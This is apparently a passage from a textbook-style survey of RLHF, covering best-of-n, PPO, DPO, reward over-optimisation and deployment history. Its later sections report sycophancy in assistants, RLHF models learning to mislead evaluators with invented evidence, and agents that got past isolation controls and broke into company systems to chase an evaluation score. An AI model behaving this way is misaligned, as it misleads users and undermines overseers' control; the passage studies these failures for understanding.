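Best-of-n isolates the reward model's effect more cleanly, because the language model doesn't change. The best-known test of it is OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web with text commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained it with SFT on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser. They then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons and used it either to train the SFT model with PPO or to choose the best of 64 of the SFT model's answers.

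People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's answers 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n did little better than best-of-n alone. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. One wouldn't expect that from imitation alone, though Nakano and colleagues allow that a model might achieve it by being less erratic than the people it copies.

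Nakano and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's score by about 0.13 points, on a scale where a one-point lead means winning 73% of comparisons. At that rate, SFT would need roughly five to six times as many demonstrations to match PPO's gain, and more than 50 times as many to match best-of-64. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but by either estimate, collecting comparisons looks like a good use of labellers' time.

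Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why PPO gained less than best-of-n from the same reward model. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then score what it found. PPO needs careful tuning, which best-of-n does not. Most of the reward model's training data came from SFT and best-of-n answers, so its scores may have been less reliable on PPO's answers. The researchers also caution that the comparison between SFT and PPO depends on the baseline, because adjusting the number of passes over the demonstrations and the randomness of sampling closed much of the gap they had originally seen.

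Best-of-16 and PPO rank differently in other studies. Kirk and colleagues found best-of-16 better than PPO at summarising but worse at following instructions. In the SuperHF experiments, PPO and SuperHF both scored higher than best-of-16 when they started from the instruction-tuned model.

Best-of-n has a limit that may explain some of this. Choosing from 64 answers can raise the probability of any one answer by a factor of at most 64, so an answer that the SFT model writes once in a million times will still hardly ever appear. PPO and repeated rounds of expert iteration can go much further because each update builds on the last. Best-of-64 also requires generating 64 answers to every question for as long as the model is in use. PPO does most of its extra computation once, during training, and Nakano and colleagues found that it helped somewhat when less computation was available for each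 answer.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

Best-of-n, expert iteration and PPO all use a reward model to shift probability towards better answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) gives a reason for seeing them as related. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution and multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits new evidence. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective has exactly this form. The SFT model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ measures the evidence that an answer is good, and the ideal policy is the updated distribution, or posterior.

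On this view, PPO approximates the posterior by variational inference, adjusting the policy to minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this result was already known in research on control as inference. The interpretation is useful because it separates the target, which is defined by the SFT model, the reward and $\beta$, from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning is only one such method.

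In the email example, the rewards were 1 for the good reply, 0 for the mediocre one and −2 for the harmful one. Suppose a developer samples replies from the SFT model and keeps each with probability $\exp(r-1)$, which is 100% for the good reply, 37% for the mediocre one and 5% for the harmful one. The remaining replies are 88% good, 12% mediocre and 0.3% harmful, the same shares as the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$. SFT on those replies would therefore converge to the RLHF policy without any reinforcement learning. This needs few extra samples here because the developer keeps about four replies in five. If the best reply appeared once in a million samples, the developer would have to discard almost everything, and it would be far more practical to improve the model gradually.

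*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

If the reward and the SFT model determine the ideal policy, then the ideal policy and the SFT model also determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses this to train on comparisons directly. By the formula for the optimum, an answer's reward is $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms, which nobody can compute, cancel. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and putting the difference into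 the reward model's loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the loss for fitting a reward model, except that the rewards are computed from the language model's own probabilities. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of the winning response and halved that of the losing one. The ratio between them is then four times as large, which corresponds to a rater who prefers the winner 80% of the time, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. DPO is also much simpler to implement than RLHF with PPO, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises.

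DPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third a probability of zero. The only comparison prefers the first answer to the second. A policy that never writes the second answer has the lowest possible DPO loss, even if it writes the first 10% of the time and the third 90%. PPO could not produce this policy, because the starting model never writes the third answer.

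The proof depends on the third answer having zero probability. If it had any chance, a reward model fitted to the same single comparison might also give it a very high score, and PPO would train the policy toward it. In practice, though, PPO treats unseen answers differently from DPO because it samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies directly to whatever the policy has started to write. In a small test with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23% even though that answer was missing from the comparisons. The reward model overrated unseen answers too, but PPO with its KL penalty still learned the right policy.

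Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments on dialogue and programming, whereas the original DPO paper reports that DPO, with almost no tuning, did as well as PPO or better. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak PPO results in earlier academic work partly to poor implementation. They improved their own PPO implementation with larger batches, rescaled advantages and a slowly updated reference model. These results make PPO look stronger, but they don't identify which part of it helps, because PPO differs from DPO in having a separate reward model, training on new answers generated by the model and using a different optimisation algorithm.

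### Fresh answers

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the DPO loss and varied how recently the model had written the answers it trained on. The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for chat. In offline training, this model wrote all the answers before training began, whereas in online training the current model wrote new answers at every step. A semi-online version updated the model writing the answers only every 5, 10 or 100 steps. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and an existing reward model scored answers to ordinary chat requests.

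| Training | Mathematics problems solved (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) | Chat score (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on all three tests. Training on slightly old answers worked nearly as well as training on new ones, though Arena-Hard scores dropped noticeably when the researchers waited 10 steps instead of 5. GRPO matched online DPO on mathematics, but did worse on AlpacaEval and better on Arena-Hard. Neither combining the GRPO and DPO losses on the mathematics problems nor adding an SFT term to DPO made much difference. The exact loss seems to matter much less once a model trains on recent answers.

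Online training also has the reward model score many more answers. The chat experiment used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 steps covered them all. Over the full 1,500 steps, offline DPO would have reused the same answers nearly 50 times, while the online version kept getting new ones. The researchers selected the best point in each run, which limits the damage from overtraining, but part of the gap may be due to the number of scored answers, not only to their freshness.

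Tajwar and colleagues' *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes training on the model's fresh answers and lowering the probability of bad ones as two ways to make training "mode-seeking". SFT heavily penalizes a model for giving very low probability to answers its demonstrators write, so a model that can't match them exactly tends to spread its probability widely. Under mode-seeking training, the heavy penalty is for writing answers that the target makes rare, so the model concentrates on a few good answers. If this is right, the two techniques have partly the same effect, and a method that uses one may gain less from adding the other.

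### Why a separate reward model can help

It is odd that fresh answers help when a reward model scores them. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons, which DPO also trains on, and sampling more answers adds no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

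They then tested this by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, with offline and online DPO on the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues. Offline DPO used the original human comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same starting model, settings and number of updates for both. Online DPO still won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training a finished DPO model further with online DPO also improved it, without any new human data.

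Swamy and colleagues found each of the usual explanations incomplete. Better control over the distance from the starting model couldn't explain the gap, because both conditions used the same penalty. If extra samples made optimisation easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it hardly did. Reward models were better than DPO models at ranking unfamiliar answers, as other researchers had found, but they were already better on familiar ones. None of this fully explained why a reward model learns more from the same comparisons.

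One explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge a route by learning only that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds the behaviour that follows from it. DPO has to learn the complicated behaviour directly from the preference comparisons.

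This explanation has the merit of making testable predictions. If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should do about as well as a large one, and it did when the researchers used it to pick the best of several summaries. The advantage of online training should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. It shrank to about one point when the researchers tried summaries of only two words. It disappeared when they used ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order. A judge needs to know the reference summary to compute this score, and a model that knows it can simply write it out, so judging is no easier than writing.

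These tests changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement of any kind, and GPT-4o supplied both the comparisons and the final verdicts for them. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough comparisons. They saw no sign of this in their data, and they infer that summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had.

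### How much credit belongs to reinforcement learning

Judgements of answers seem to account for much of RLHF's advantage over SFT. In WebGPT, using a reward model without reinforcement learning improved results more than using the same reward model with PPO. SuperHF used a reward model with a supervised loss, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO kept about half the gain. The evidence that PPO itself matters is weaker. Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a close relative of PPO, and studies comparing PPO with simpler methods disagree, often because one side had a badly tuned baseline.

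The evidence that training on fresh answers makes the difference is much stronger. It helped by a wide margin in both of the studies that kept the loss the same. Whether reinforcement learning deserves the credit depends on how it is defined. Many researchers would define it as repeatedly sampling from the current model, scoring the answers and training on them. Online DPO does this, although its loss resembles a supervised one, and so does expert iteration. If reinforcement learning means only PPO, it deserves much less credit.

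These studies are also weaker evidence about human feedback than about feedback in general, because a program judged the mathematics answers in Lanchantin and colleagues' work and GPT models made many of the other judgements. Among these studies, WebGPT has the clearest test in which people both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, and in that test best-of-64 beat PPO. Researchers also disagree about why fresh answers help. Tajwar and colleagues emphasise the direction in which training pushes the model, Xu and colleagues the answers missing from a fixed dataset, and Swamy and colleagues the simplicity of judging. More than one of these explanations could be true, and their relative importance may well vary between a two-line summary and a long conversation.

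## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised

RLHF lets a developer control a model only as well as the reward model scores its answers. In the example of the student's late assignment, the SFT model recommended forging a doctor's note 5% of the time, and RLHF made that advice rare because the reward model scored it −2. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores it +3, perhaps because raters tended to prefer the reply that seemed most likely to get the student out of trouble. The good reply still scores 1 and the mediocre one 0.

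With $\beta = 1$, the weights are now 1.903 for the good reply, 0.25 for the mediocre one and 0.05 × 20.09 = 1.004 for forgery. They total 3.157, so forgery's share is 32%, whereas SFT on the same demonstrations would have left it at 5%.

| Training | Forgery if the reward model scores it −2 | Forgery if the reward model scores it +3 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5% | 5% |
| RLHF, β = 2 | 1.3% | 14% |
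| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.3% | 32% |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 0.02% | 79% |

A low $\beta$ gives the most control when the learned reward is right, but it also does the most damage when that reward is wrong. The developer may not notice the damage during training because the learned reward still rises. At $\beta = 1$, its average rises from 0.85 to 1.56, while the average correct reward for the same answers falls from 0.60 to about −0.03.

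Milder errors in the reward model do less harm. At $\beta = 1$, forgery becomes more common only if its score is above about 0.8. If the reward model misses the harm and gives forgery a neutral score of zero, forgery's share still falls to 2.3%, because the good reply scores higher. So RLHF can still make a bad answer less common when the reward model fails to penalise it, but not when the reward model scores it very highly. SFT also produces errors, but they stay roughly in proportion to the share of bad demonstrations.

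### How quality falls while the score rises

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimisation develops. They used a reward model in place of human judges because the work would have required a very large number of judgements.

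"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as the truth. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements. They then optimised an SFT model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score as they went.

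The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores fitted these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at the start and $b$ how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, quality would peak when the developer chooses from about 150 answers and return to its starting level at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance of its peak. To go too far with best-of-n, a developer has to generate exponentially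 more answers, while with PPO they only have to continue training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it still fitted. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. As the reward model grew, $b$ fell smoothly, while in reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed. If $a$ stays the same in the best-of-n formula, halving $b$ doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than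 one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose that real quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in quality, and error accounts for the other point. Selecting for higher scores would therefore always improve quality, though only by half as much as the scores suggest.

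Quality falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any rater would want. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT.

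However, a gold reward model is only a substitute for human judges, and two reward models may share mistakes that people would not make. Stiennon and colleagues had already run a smaller test with human judges. They used PPO to train several summarisation policies against one early reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

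Replacing the learned reward with a simple metric would not have avoided the problem. When the researchers chose summaries by ROUGE, a word-overlap score, quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. When labellers compared pairs of summaries from an RLHF model, ROUGE matched their preferences about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched them 62% of the time.

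### Remedies and their limits

The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near the SFT model, but it weakens the effect of correct and mistaken rewards alike. In the forgery example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 reduces the harm from the wrong score from 32% to 14%, but with the right score it more than quadruples the forgery that remains. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, policies with and without it had about the same gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, developers still need new human judgements to find out where to stop.

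Fresh comparisons deal with the error itself. A policy that recommends forgery a third of the time will soon put it in front of labellers, and if they reject it, the next reward model can learn the right score. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

Here $d$ is the total distance over all the rounds. The formula assumes that each round is as productive as the last, which implies that ten rounds could bring ten times the improvement of one. The researchers expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because improvement can't continue at that rate for long. New rounds don't remove the random errors described above, and they correct a systematic error only if the raters can see it.

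Collecting more comparisons in advance seems to bring rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule in which the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Taken at face value, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable improvement by only about 22%. The rule fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the theory assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Comparisons that concentrate on the latest model's highest-scoring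 answers might well be worth more.

Developers can also train several reward models and reward an answer only when the models agree, for instance by using the lowest score. If one model gives forgery +3 and another gives it −2, the policy receives −2. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. An ensemble catches errors that differ from model to model, but if all the raters liked the forged note, every reward model trained on their choices may give it a high score too.

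Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the win rates of DPO-type methods, as judged by GPT-4, follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

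### Sycophancy

These remedies all assume that people's judgements are right and that the reward model copies them imperfectly. But people also make systematic mistakes, one of which is favouring answers that agree with their own views. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's false belief.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user hinted at a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

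The researchers examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to see whether human feedback encouraged this. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

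The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeable answers were the best of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to be sycophantic, so users would seldom see anything as persuasive.

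Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds, but during reinforcement learning Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so some of its sycophancy must have come from the base model and SFT. Sharma and colleagues point out that training against a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but training against this one did not.

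*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of comparisons, taking account of whether the user's claim was valid. It suggests that human preferences do favour validating answers, but unevenly. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect differed between datasets, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Raters are right to reward agreement with a correct claim, but a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is correct.

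In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The update, which reached all users on 25 April, flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the effect and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the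 main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points.

The checks before launch missed the problem. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' approval. That approval was weak evidence that the model was fine, because it was the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

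The episode is mixed evidence about RLHF. By OpenAI's account, one reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until others weakened its influence. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who want to feel good about a conversation are also different evidence from the choices of trained labellers with written instructions. The case does show that changing the mix of rewards can alter the tone of a whole product, for better or worse, in a single update.

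### Can a model learn to mislead its raters?

A sycophantic answer pleases a rater who holds a false belief. More worryingly, RLHF may make wrong answers more convincing to a careful and neutral rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed to have found this under ordinary training conditions.

The researchers had models either answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer, or write a program. They first trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT, then with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the few simple tests that people tended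 to write. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge a reading answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

After PPO, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that both the SFT and RLHF models got wrong, evaluators were much more likely to accept the RLHF model's answer.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, SFT | Wrong answers accepted, RLHF |
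|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The RLHF model supported its wrong answers to reading questions with more consistent arguments and made-up evidence that was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

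Researchers who later examined the code argued that the training conditions were highly unusual. During reinforcement learning, the program cut each reading passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually couldn't see the information it needed. The reward models saw the question and the argument but none of the passage. The model had no way to work out the right answer and no reward for finding it, so it could improve its score only by arguing better. In the critics' rerun, it chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

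The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model with room for long texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell during training as it had originally. The missing text therefore mattered but may not explain the whole result. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models. They found a milder version of the missing-text problem in the programming task, where about 30% of the task descriptions exceeded the length limit.

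Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long source either, and that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. That is a fair defence of studying the situation, but their paper had presented the setup as standard RLHF and hadn't mentioned the cuts. The experiment is best taken as evidence about an extreme case, where training will reward persuasion because neither the model nor the judge can check the facts. The experiment gives little idea of how often training rewards persuasion when both have the source. Even the critics accept that optimising for human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

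Replacing human raters with an automatic test removes their blind spots, but a model can still score well on the test without doing what the developer wants. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to Fortune (2026), the company had earlier described the models as acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the key days of the incident, and they published their findings in August (Fortune, 2026). METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer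 worked. The incident is a serious warning that capable agents trained by reinforcement learning may pursue a score by means their developers have forbidden. It isn't evidence about human preference ratings, because the agents were pursuing an automatic test's score and no rater had compared or approved their actions.

### Lost skills and unstable training

RLHF has costs even when the reward is sound. Besides less varied answers and needless refusals, InstructGPT's developers found that reinforcement learning lowered its scores on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. The reward model had no reason to protect those skills, since few customers' prompts called for them. The developers therefore added a third term to the training objective:

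$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

This is the base model's original objective, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. While the reward pushes the policy towards answers that labellers like, the new term keeps the probability of ordinary text $z$ high. Adding it recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. But it seems to have lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, where the version without the term had done better. SFT can also damage existing skills, and it did so more than reinforcement learning in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

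PPO is also harder to run than SFT. SFT updates one network towards fixed answers, while PPO uses four networks: the policy, the frozen SFT model, the reward model and the value function. The policy's answers change throughout training, so the value function has to keep adjusting its estimates, and errors in those estimates lead to bad policy updates. In their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function a separate network because its updates to a shared one could destroy part of what the policy had learned in pretraining. InstructGPT's developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training one that large could be unstable. Smaller teams have had more trouble, and most of the PPO runs by Mukobi and colleagues failed to raise the reward.

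## How deployed models came to be trained with RLHF

The InstructGPT paper describes models trained with PPO, but for most of 2022 OpenAI's customers used models trained differently. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service that lets other businesses' software use its models. It added in a side note that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI did not explain the difference until late that year, in an index of its models for researchers. According to the index, it had used supervised fine-tuning to train text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, its main instruction-following models until then. Text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, was the first in the series trained using PPO with a reward model.

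OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME. Labellers rated the overall quality of its models' answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned on those that scored 7 out of 7, along with human-written demonstrations. In the example of the student's email, suppose labellers give full marks to 60% of the good replies, 5% of the mediocre ones and 0.1% of the harmful ones. The replies that pass are then 97% good, 3% mediocre and 0.01% harmful, a better mix than the RLHF policy produced with $\beta = 1$. But a person has to read every candidate, and in this example more than half are discarded. A reward model can score as many answers as the developer wants to generate.

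Many readers had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. One researcher spent months discussing its tendency to give nearly the same answer repeatedly, which he attributed to RLHF, and none of the dozens of people he talked to corrected him. The tendency was real, so either fine-tuning on selected answers also makes a model's answers less varied, or the selected answers already lacked variety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the selected answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 was partly imitating the answers of RLHF models.

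*OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a later forum thread, accuses the company of misleading people for ten months. One reply is that OpenAI never explicitly claimed the two were the same model, but that its documentation was easy to misread and it did little to clear up the confusion. That seems about right, although "slightly different" understates the difference, since the method left out reinforcement learning. OpenAI sold instruction-following models for most of a year without using PPO to train them.

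### What changed between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

The two models are tempting to compare because OpenAI built both on the newer GPT-3.5 base model and sold both to the same customers. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested them side by side the week text-davinci-003 came out. Scale, a data-labelling company, had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in the result.

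The first test was to sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about as good as text-davinci-002's with examples. So PPO may have made the model much easier to prompt for this task without adding much to its ability.

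The new model was also much better at verse. When asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-002 rhymed "descends" with "ends" and then stopped rhyming, while text-davinci-003 used rhyming couplets for most of the poem. Scoring whole answers might help a model learn to rhyme, since rhyme is a property of the whole text, but it can't fully explain the improvement because FeedME's labellers also rated whole answers.

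The new model's summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer than the old model's. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words instead of 23. Scale judged most of the extra material useful, but recommended the older model to anyone who wanted brevity. The summarisation and InstructGPT experiments raised the same suspicion about length.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of PPO. OpenAI noted that models trained by the same method could differ in their data, because it used the best datasets available at the time. Eight months of new demonstrations and comparisons could account for some of the improvement.

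### ChatGPT and the companies that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after text-davinci-003. The company says it used the InstructGPT procedure, adapted to conversation. Trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT demonstrations, rewritten as dialogue, and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on the result. To collect comparisons for the reward models, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked out one of the model's messages, sampled alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fitted the reward models, ran PPO and repeated the process several times.

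In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was wordy and invented facts. It attributed the wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimisation. It attributed the invented facts to both training methods, because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to draw on and supervised training had the flaw that Schulman described at Berkeley five months later.

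*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and DeepMind's Sparrow as the applications that brought RLHF to public attention, though DeepMind kept Sparrow as a research system. Their developers gave somewhat different reasons for choosing RLHF.

OpenAI's reason was largely economic. Ouyang and colleagues argued that training an existing model to follow instructions was cheap compared with training a larger one, and helped users more. Anthropic had found in 2021 that, on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, models trained on preferences were better at recognising good answers than models trained by imitation. Its researchers also worried that training a model to be harmless would make it less capable. In their 2022 experiments this happened to small models, but larger models did as well or better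 on standard language tests after RLHF. DeepMind said it asked people which replies they preferred because nobody can say exactly what makes a conversation successful.

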